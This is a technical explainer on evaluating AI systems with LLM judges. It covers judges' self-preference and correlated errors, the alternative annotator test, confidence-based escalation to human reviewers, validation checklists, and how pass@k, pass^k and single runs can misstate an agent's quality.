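A judge that often picks its own model's answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be the best. Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing which model had written them. The measure of self-preference is

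average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

The table shows five of the eight judges. The average ranks are calculated from the published figures, and 1 is the best rank.

| Judge | Its ranking of its own answers | The other judges' ranking of them | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
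| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5's self-preference was about as high as it could be, since the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce self-preference, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown on the same 200 questions. Removing the rubric also made little difference.

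Some of this may come from the judge repeating its own mistakes rather than preferring its own writing. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe will tend to recommend it and then, as judge, approve of the recommendation. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked earlier findings by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often favoured that answer too, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. Ansari and colleagues had no such control. Whatever the cause, a model is likely to get a higher score from itself than from other judges, so developers shouldn't use it as the only judge of its own output.

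The preference can extend to other models from the same family, meaning models that share a developer and a name, such as Llama or Qwen. Awuni and colleagues found that answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the other judges. Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points when judges were compared on the same answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better.

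Familiarity may explain much of this family effect. The judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges were also modestly more lenient towards models from their own families, but this didn't change the models' ranking.

Judges from different developers can also share a preference for AI-written text in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. The models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance. But each model preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. A mixed panel can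 dilute each model's preference for its own text, but it would still favour AI-written text.

### Repeating or replacing the judge

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt because language models choose their words partly at random. In an early test, *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three judges grade the same answers 100 times, changing only the random seed. Agreement among the three ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across runs. Fixing the settings doesn't remove the variation entirely. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), some judges were about 40 times as stable as others, and verdicts changed most often when two answers were nearly tied.

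Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but not leniency, the tendency to pass bad answers or score them too high. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. One judge gave the same score in all three runs for 92% of the answers, and the other did so for 97%. Yet their scores were on average 10 and 23 points higher than people's on a 0–100 scale.

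Evaluators also have to replace judges when a better model comes out or a developer withdraws an old one. Yang and colleagues studied these replacements with four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges.

| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, deliberately misleading pairs | 46% | 68% |
| Chatbot Arena, people's preferences | 63% | 69% |
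| PandaLM, general pairs | 78% | 77% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical answers | 60% | 53% |

The larger judge was much better on LLMBar but no better on the last two tests. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases showed a clear improvement, both between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points. The stronger judges were less sensitive to answer order, though. Swapping the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models.

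Two judges that are each 90% accurate can give the same chatbot pass rates 20 points apart if one errs only by passing bad outputs and the other only by failing good ones. Current judges disagree often enough for this to matter. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), pairs of judges from four developers disagreed on 10% to 22% of the same 300 conversations, mostly borderline ones. A team that changes its judge should run the new one on old outputs, including the calibration set, before comparing scores over time.

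### When does a panel help?

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time (0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896). If the judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

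Real panels fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, the three judges are all right or all wrong together on a share c of the items and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then also c, and the panel's accuracy is

0.80c + 0.896(1 − c)

With a correlation of 0.39, this gives 85.9%, so the panel gains about six points instead of nearly ten.

That correlation comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine LLMs from seven families. On three of the tasks, each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli converted the average correlation into a number of effective votes:

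effective votes = judges / [1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes (1/0.391). The table compares the panel's accuracy with its best member's and with the accuracy expected if the judges erred independently.

| Task | Error correlation | Panel | Best judge | Expected if independent |
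|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.39 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same question, other texts (SNLI) | 0.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge beat the panel on three tasks and practically matched it on the fourth. This can happen even when errors are independent, if the judges differ enough in ability. For example, a majority vote of one judge that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 70% of the time is right only 86.8% of the time. But a team needs human labels to find out which judge is best. Without them, a panel is safer than a judge picked at random. On MNLI, the panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than its average member.

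Some of the shared errors on the first three tasks may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was highest on RewardBench, where the labels are more clear-cut. When all nine judges gave the same verdict on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so unanimity is not a good reason to skip human review.

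Choosing judges from different developers helped little. On MNLI, judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges' votes barely helped. RAND found a similar result on AgentHarm, where the best panel of three judges was no more accurate than GPT-4o alone.

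Asking one judge several times usually helps even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between repeated verdicts from MiniMax models on LLMBar, and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Taking three or five votes instead of one hardly changed accuracy.

### Fourteen judges that missed the same mistakes

Leniency is especially hard for a panel to correct, because a majority vote among lenient judges is lenient too. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Consensus*, using 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They had 14 LLMs write feedback on the programs, then had the same 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found that about 7.5% of it was wrong.

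The judges typically passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most errors, but it still passed 46.5% of the invalid feedback and rejected 16% of the valid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught it.

The researchers compared several ways of estimating the share of a model's feedback that was valid:

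| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One LLM judge, worst case | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Reject if at least 4 of 14 judges object | 2.8 |
| Correction from human labels | 1.2 |

Leniency doesn't explain the first two figures. The worst single estimate was too low, at 75.2% for a model whose true figure was 92.8%. About a tenth of all verdicts were missing at first, and majority voting improved mainly when the researchers recovered those lost because the judges didn't follow the required format.

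Letting four judges overrule the other ten worked better because it counteracted leniency. But the researchers needed human labels to find that four worked best, and another task might need a different number.

The most accurate method used human labels to estimate each judge's false-pass and false-fail rates, then estimated the true shares of valid feedback that best explained all the judges' verdicts. Its 1.2-point error came from using labels for five models to predict the sixth. That figure appears to be an average across the six test models, while the four-vote rule's 2.8 points is its largest error on any of the six, so comparing them may exaggerate the method's advantage. Still, the method matched the best panel when it had labels for one model and beat it with labels for two. Without any labels, its error was 15.8 points.

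This method assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's feedback. Fiedler's results on biology questions show that this assumption can be wrong. A judge's scores also become less valid when developers optimise their systems against them.

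## When can a judge replace a human rater, and which cases should go back to people?

An LLM judge only has to be about as good as the human rater it would replace, because human raters make mistakes too. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test.

### Comparing the judge with each rater in turn

The alternative annotator test needs at least three people who have labelled the same outputs, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 outputs. It works as follows:

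1. Leave out one rater. For each output, measure how closely the judge's label matches the remaining raters' labels, and how closely the left-out rater's label does.
2. Calculate the share of outputs on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because the judge is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
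4. Count a win for the judge if its share exceeds the rater's reduced share by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of raters the judge beats, and the judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

Suppose three of the housing charity's advisers and a judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers. On 16 answers, the judge disagrees with all three advisers. Adviser A disagrees with everyone else on 14 answers, B on 10 and C on 2. The other 58 answers produce only ties.

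| Adviser left out | Judge at least as close | Adviser at least as close | Adviser's lead | Does the judge win with an allowance of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 86% | 2 points | Yes |
| B | 84% | 90% | 6 points | Yes |
| C | 84% | 98% | 14 points | No |

C's lead is below 20 points, but 100 answers are too few to rule out a true lead of 20 or more, so the judge does not beat C. It beats the other two advisers, which gives it a winning rate of 0.67. That is enough to pass, even though the judge contradicted a unanimous panel on 16 answers. With the allowance of 0.1 used for crowd workers, the same judge would not beat any of the three.

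The size of the allowance can affect whether a judge passes as much as the choice of judge does. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four LLMs on ten datasets, nearly all the LLMs passed when it was above 0.3 and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested allowance is largest when the raters are experts, because experts cost the most, but mistakes on expert-rated tasks often do the most harm. A team should choose the allowance before it sees the results, and choose a small one if a wrong verdict could hurt somebody.

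A judge may also pass on one quality and fail on another. On photographs of skin lesions, every LLM tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape. A poor judge can pass when most of the labels are the same. In one set of summaries, 89% of the human ratings for factual consistency were the top score, so a judge that always gave that score would have passed. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

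The test also needs enough labels from each rater. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, which made the winning rate uninformative. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring who gave which label. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each output, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth, so if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60 among the humans, it can fall to 0.56 with the judge included. Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed. When each judge used the best of its prompts, 95 passed, though picking the best prompt afterwards may overstate how well the judges do.

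### A judge that passed only on human-written work

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the alternative annotator test to German law exams, in which students write a full solution to a case. The study used 45 solutions to 15 cases. For each case, one solution was written by a person without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by an LLM alone. The study counts the first two as human-written. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing its origin. The expert who had written the case also graded each solution, but not blind.

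The researchers first took the expert's grade as the standard and tested, for each reviewer, whether the judge or the reviewer came closer to it. GPT-5.4 mini beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, for a winning rate of 0.60, but none on LLM-written ones. The winning rates were the same when the other reviewers' grades were the standard, as in the table's last two rows.

| GPT-5.4 mini compared with the blind reviewers | Human-written | LLM-written |
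|---|---|---|
| Judge's average minus reviewers' average, out of 100 | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| Average size of the gap on one solution | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Judge at least as close as the left-out reviewer | 62% | 41% |
| Winning rate | 0.60 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 mini's average score was almost exactly right on both kinds of solution because its errors cancelled out, as when a judge scores one solution 13 points too high and another 13 points too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored LLM-written solutions 18 points too high on average, but its errors varied only about half as much as GPT-5.4 mini's. Subtracting a constant from each judge's scores would therefore improve Gemini's individual grades a lot but GPT-5.4 mini's hardly at all.

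The LLM-written solutions don't seem to have been harder for people to grade, since reviewers agreed on them about as well as on the unaided human ones. But each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 LLM-written solutions, which makes a win hard to achieve. Claude Opus 4.7 came closer than one reviewer on seven of nine solutions, and that did not count as a win. GPT-5.4 mini's winning rate of 0.00 therefore doesn't show that it was worse than every reviewer. The pass is just as uncertain, because the result against a single reviewer changes the winning rate by 0.2 and no judge's 95% interval lay entirely above 0.5.

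The fall from 62% to 41% is better evidence of a real difference, because it doesn't depend on each small comparison reaching significance. None of the six judges passed the test on LLM-written solutions when compared with the blind reviewers. Evaluators mostly use judges to grade LLMs' work, so they shouldn't rely on a test that used only human-written work.

### When the raters are wrong

In the housing example, the 16 answers on which the judge disagreed with all three advisers count against it even if it was right every time. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority's verdict or, for scores, the raters' average. The test therefore measures agreement with the available raters, and a judge that misses an error they all missed is counted as successful. A judge that graded like a professional translator could have failed the test against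 the crowd workers who preferred literal translations.

Without an answer key, agreement among careful experts is often the best available evidence, and Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts where possible. But agreement is good evidence of the truth only if the raters' mistakes are mostly independent. In simulations where raters saw the true label with some noise, Omar and colleagues' test was good at accepting judges that were less noisy than the raters. These simulations don't show how the test would perform if the raters shared a mistake.

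A team can check for mistakes that the raters and the judge share by adding some outputs whose correct verdict it already knows, such as good answers edited to include a wrong deadline. If both the raters and the judge miss the error, a high winning rate is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

### Letting the judge decide only when it is confident

Replacing a rater doesn't have to be all or nothing. In selective judging, the judge decides the cases on which its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the rest go to a stronger judge or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human labels to set the threshold so that this guarantee holds:

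P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the highest rate of disagreement the evaluator will accept. An unlucky calibration set could still produce a threshold that is too low, so the evaluator also chooses δ, a limit on the probability of that happening.

Suppose α is 15%, δ is 10%, and people have labelled 500 cases. On the 200 cases where the judge is most confident, it disagrees with people on 20, or 10%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 13%, which is below α, so the team tries a lower threshold. On the 300 most confident cases, the judge disagrees with people on 42, or 14%. The true rate could now be as high as about 17%, which is above α, so the team goes back to the higher threshold. The judge then decides about 40% of new cases.

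LLMs tend to be overconfident about whether people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues gave the judge examples of five people's past choices, one person at a time, and averaged the five predictions. On one dataset, this cut the average gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its rate of agreement with people from 0.22 to 0.10. A poor measure of confidence leaves more cases undecided, but the guarantee still holds as long as disagreement generally rises when confidence falls.

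In the experiments, the small model Mistral 7B judged each case first. If its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. If none of the three reached the required confidence, the case stayed undecided.

| Material | Required agreement | Decided | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 80% | 79% | 21% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63% | 37% |
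| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 56% | 44% |

When GPT-4 had to decide every Chatbot Arena case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. Raising the required agreement from 80% to 85% nearly doubled the number of cases left undecided. At 85%, people would have to label about 3,700 of every 10,000 comparisons, and as many as 950 of the judge's 6,300 verdicts could still differ from theirs. These models are old, but newer ones may not do much better on this material, since judges have hardly improved at predicting people's preferences on MT-Bench.

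The undecided cases were also harder for people. On average, 82% of raters chose the majority's answer on them, compared with 90% on the cases the judges decided, so one person's verdict may not settle an undecided case. Evaluators can't just drop these cases either, because a chatbot's score would then cover only the easier comparisons.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases come from the same source as the later ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs. But all the answers came from Chatbot Arena, and switching from human-written to LLM-written work could be a bigger change than switching between chatbots.

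The guarantee also applies only to average agreement. An average of 85% could mean 90% on routine housing questions and only 40% on questions about withholding rent, if those make up a tenth of cases. The charity would need a separate threshold for the rent-withholding questions, and enough labels to set it.

### Why accepted cases still need checking

A judge that can't recognize a wrong dose may confidently approve it. The case then never reaches a stronger judge or a person who could have caught the error.

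Agreement between judges has the same weakness. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) has two judges grade each answer and uses a third only if they disagree. This saves money, and the combined verdicts matched people's closely on factual questions with reference answers. But if the first two judges make the same mistake, they agree, so the third isn't used. Kohli's nine judges, for example, sometimes all gave the same wrong verdict.

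People can find such errors only by reviewing some of the cases the judge accepted with confidence. The sample has to be random, because choosing suspicious cases would again miss errors in the ones that look fine. Suppose a judge has decided 6,000 cases and experts review 200 of them. If they find 12 wrong verdicts, the error rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 10%. If they find none, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or 90 cases.

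Catching rare but dangerous errors requires larger samples. If 1% of accepted cases contain such an error, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing all of them, while a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. A team can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from the kinds of cases where a mistake would do the most harm, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

The reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdict before they make their own judgment, since it could anchor them. They should also have more time, expertise or reference material than the people who labelled the calibration set. Otherwise they may miss the same errors and confirm a mistaken verdict.

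### Minimum checks before using a judge

Several 2026 proposals set out what evaluators should check before relying on a judge. Norman and colleagues turned their findings into a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol". The findings support correcting agreement for chance, testing on more than one benchmark, and measuring position bias as well as repeatability. Dev and colleagues also recommend stress-testing a judge before using its scores to compare models.

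Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, start by checking whether the judge returns usable verdicts, whether it prefers one of two identical answers, and whether it picks the better of two different ones. The last check is necessary because a judge that calls every pair a tie would pass the other two. In their main test, two judges never preferred either answer in 102 pairs of identical answers. But with a stricter prompt, one of them chose the better answer only 59% of the time, down from 82%. Another judge passed overall on 485 items, yet with the strict prompt it was right on only 58 of 154 items about following precise instructions.

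*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls for a pass mark set in advance and human labels on a representative sample. It also rules out letting a model judge itself and recommends repeating the checks whenever the provider updates the model. Yang and colleagues focus on what evaluators should report, as does a checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

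| Proposal | Main requirement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | The judge can replace one human label without lowering agreement much | Disagreement rises by no more than 10% |
| Usami and colleagues | Usable verdicts, no preference between identical answers, and correct choices between different ones | At most 1% unusable, under 5% false preferences, and at least 75% correct after allowing for chance |
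| *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* | Agreement with human labels on a representative sample | Set in advance, for example a correlation above 0.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Report the slice judged, the judge's bias and, for panels, how far the judges' errors are correlated | None |

The pass marks measure different things, so a judge can meet one and fail another. For example, a judge that scores everything 20 points too high can still have a correlation above 0.7. Checking for identical answers is a good first step because it needs no human labels and can quickly rule out a faulty judge. But only a comparison with human labels on the team's own task can show whether the judge is good enough for it.

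The proposals also differ on what a judge may do once it passes. Omar and colleagues treat a pass as grounds for replacing a human annotator. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* would use judges mainly for screening and for catching problems in new versions, not for final approval when the stakes are high. Limiting judges in this way is safer for the housing charity's answers about withholding rent, because the alternative annotator test can pass a judge that contradicts all three advisers on 16 of 100 answers.

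## Why can one run, or the best of k attempts, misstate quality?

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can produce a misleading score, because the score also depends on how many attempts the judge grades. An AI system may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so a single run can make the system look better or worse than it is. This variation is separate from the variation in a judge's verdicts on the same answer.

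Evaluators who run each task several times must choose how to combine the results. pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. Each is an average over tasks, and different metrics can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an AI agent attempts a task five times and succeeds twice. The estimate of pass@1 is 2/5, or 40%. For k = 2, imagine drawing two of the five attempts at random. There are ten possible pairs. Both attempts succeed in one pair, both fail in three, and exactly one succeeds in the other six. pass@2 is therefore 7/10 and pass^2 is 1/10. With n attempts and c successes, the same counting gives

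pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The evaluator calculates this for each task and averages the results.

Estimates that use the observed success rate, c/n, directly are biased: on average, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is too low and (c/n)^k is too high. For example, an agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a true pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. Over many tests of ten attempts each, the counting formula would average 16.8%, while (c/n)^8 would average 28.7%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, gives both versions. Readers comparing pass^k scores across papers need to know which version each paper uses.

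The counting formula can still be far off on a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. The formula's errors cancel out only over many tasks.

pass@k comes from research on code generation. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the counting formula for it. They were testing Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems with about eight tests each. Earlier evaluators had generated exactly k programs per problem and checked whether any passed, which gave noisy results. Chen and colleagues generated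 200 programs per problem instead. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

They also found that the best temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, depends on k. For one model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a success. If a developer reports the best score for each measure, the scores may therefore come from different temperatures, and a user couldn't get both with a single setting.

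The formula works only if n counts separate attempts. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe code that instead counts the test cases for a single program. This mistake gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for a program that passes 4 of 10 tests and 1.000 for one that passes 2 of 5, even though both programs failed. Jiang and colleagues say current benchmarks make this mistake, but they demonstrate it only in their own code and on simulated data. They call the corrected score "reliability@k", which is misleading because it still requires only one success in k attempts.

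Their small test does show how different the two counts can be. An agent attempted five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix problems in real software. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one of the five tasks.

### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose model A has a 20% chance of solving any task, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others.

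| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@4 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 49% | 59% | 89% | 0.00001% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model B is ahead for up to three attempts, and model A is ahead from the fourth. Both rankings are correct, because B is better for a user who gets one answer and A is better for a user who can make ten attempts and recognise a correct one.

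Real systems fall between these extremes. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models three attempts at each of 199 tasks, such as coordinating work across several online services. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were practically tied on pass@3, with 82.9% and 82.4%, a difference of one task. On pass^3, Gemini scored 57.8% and Claude 70.4%, a difference of 25 tasks.

pass@k can also hide a loss of reliability. When Ye and colleagues made 60% of the calls to outside services fail or stall, Claude Opus 4.6's pass^3 on the service tasks fell from 70.8% to 56.5%. Its pass@3 fell only from 80.8% to about 77% (calculated from the published gap between the two measures). The model could usually still find a way to finish the task, but it did so less consistently.

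More attempts do little to help an agent that keeps failing the same tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54% and a pass^3 of 31% on one group of 48 tasks. On another group of 18 tasks, both scores were zero.

### How much do single runs vary?

Many published scores for agents come from running each task once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such scores depend on luck. They ran three open models in each of two scaffolds (the software that lets a model read files and run commands), with two temperature settings per combination. Each of these 12 configurations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, or 60,000 runs in total.

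Across configurations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, scored from 28.8% to 32.4%. Someone who ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could report a three-point improvement.

Even at temperature 0, which should make a model always choose the most likely token (a word or part of a word), Qwen3-32B's scores still varied between 19.8% and 25.2% with one scaffold. Small rounding differences, which depend on how the computer groups and divides the work, can change which token is most likely, and one early change can alter the rest of the run. In two runs on the same task, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", the model looked in a single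 file and put its fix in the wrong place, while after "Let me check" it searched more widely and succeeded.

Setting the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable can also change the average score. With the simpler scaffold, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

With the other scaffold and its usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The table compares these results with those of two hypothetical agents that have the same pass@1.

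| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance of success on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Always or never solves a task | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

In a typical set of five attempts at each task, the agent would solve about 16% of tasks every time, 47% never, and 37% only sometimes. The pass@1 score doesn't show this split and isn't enough on its own to calculate pass@5.

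Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The formula behind their figures is approximately

runs per agent = 15.7 × (standard deviation between runs / difference to detect)²

The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. With that much variation, it takes 2 runs per agent to detect a 5-point difference, 9 to detect a 2-point difference, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

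These calculations concern only the 500 tasks in the benchmark. If the tasks are a random sample of the work users want done, their selection adds uncertainty that repeated runs can't remove. For M tasks with n attempts each, where p is the chance of success on a task,

variance of the average score = [variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / n] / M

With 100 tasks, model A's score has a standard error of 4 points after one attempt per task and 1.3 points after ten. Model B's standard error is 5 points however many attempts it makes. Model B would get the same score in every run, but that doesn't make the score precise, because another 100 tasks could give a different result.

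*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task as separate budgets. If an LLM judge grades the attempts, measuring the judge's errors requires a third budget. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI agents on accounting work, calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks. This reflects the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which resampling only the attempts would miss.

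### Does pass@k make comparisons steadier?

Two papers from 2025 disagree about pass@k. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for tracking a model's progress during training. Wang, Tian and colleagues generated 16 answers to each problem at successive stages of training and checked how steadily the scores rose. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between score and training time was 0.72 for pass@16 and 0.50 for pass@1.

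Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k makes rankings less stable. They had models attempt each problem from four mathematics contests 80 times, then checked how many attempts the ranking of 11 models took to settle. On one contest, the ranking by average accuracy took 27 attempts on average, compared with about 49 for the best version of pass@k. On another, the figures were 44 and about 70.

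Wang and colleagues support their claim with an approximate formula for the variance of pass@k on one task:

variance ≈ k²(1 − p)^(2(k − 1)) × p(1 − p) / n

They compare this with p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt, but that comparison changes both n and k. The division by n comes from making more attempts, and averaging n attempts reduces the variance of pass@1 by the same factor. The effect of k is the first part of the formula, k²(1 − p)^(2(k − 1)), which the table shows for k = 4.

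| Chance of success per attempt | Variance of pass@4 compared with pass@1, same number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11.8 times as large |
| 20% | 4.2 times as large |
| 50% | One quarter |
| 80% | About one thousandth |

Pass@4 is noisier than pass@1 on hard tasks and much less noisy on easy ones. The lower noise on easy tasks helps little, though, because the differences between models shrink too. If a model's success rate rises from 80% to 85%, its pass@4 rises only from 99.8% to 99.9%.

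On a single task, increasing k multiplies the noise and any small difference between two models by the same factor, k(1 − p)^(k − 1), so the models become neither easier nor harder to tell apart. Over many tasks, pass@k gives more weight to both the differences and the noise on hard tasks. Whether this makes a comparison steadier depends on which tasks the models differ on.

This may explain why the papers disagree. Wang and colleagues were following small models early in their development, and pass@16 would track the models' progress better if most of that progress was on hard problems. Hariri and colleagues ranked models by average accuracy over all 80 attempts and treated that ranking as correct. pass@1 estimates the same average, which gave it an advantage. Neither paper shows whether pass@k is generally more or less steady.

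The formula also gives noisy estimates when k is close to n. With 16 attempts, pass@16 is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. For a task with a 5% chance of success per attempt, the variance of pass@16 is 0.246, about five times that of a single attempt. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making at least two to four times as many attempts as k.

### A Bayesian alternative

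Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from an assumption about the success rate and updates it with each result. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after c successes in n attempts at a task,

estimate = m = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

variance = m(1 − m) / (n + 3)

Two successes in five attempts give an estimate of 3/7, or 43%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The evaluator averages the estimates over all tasks, combines the variances, and declares one model better only if the difference is large compared with the uncertainty.

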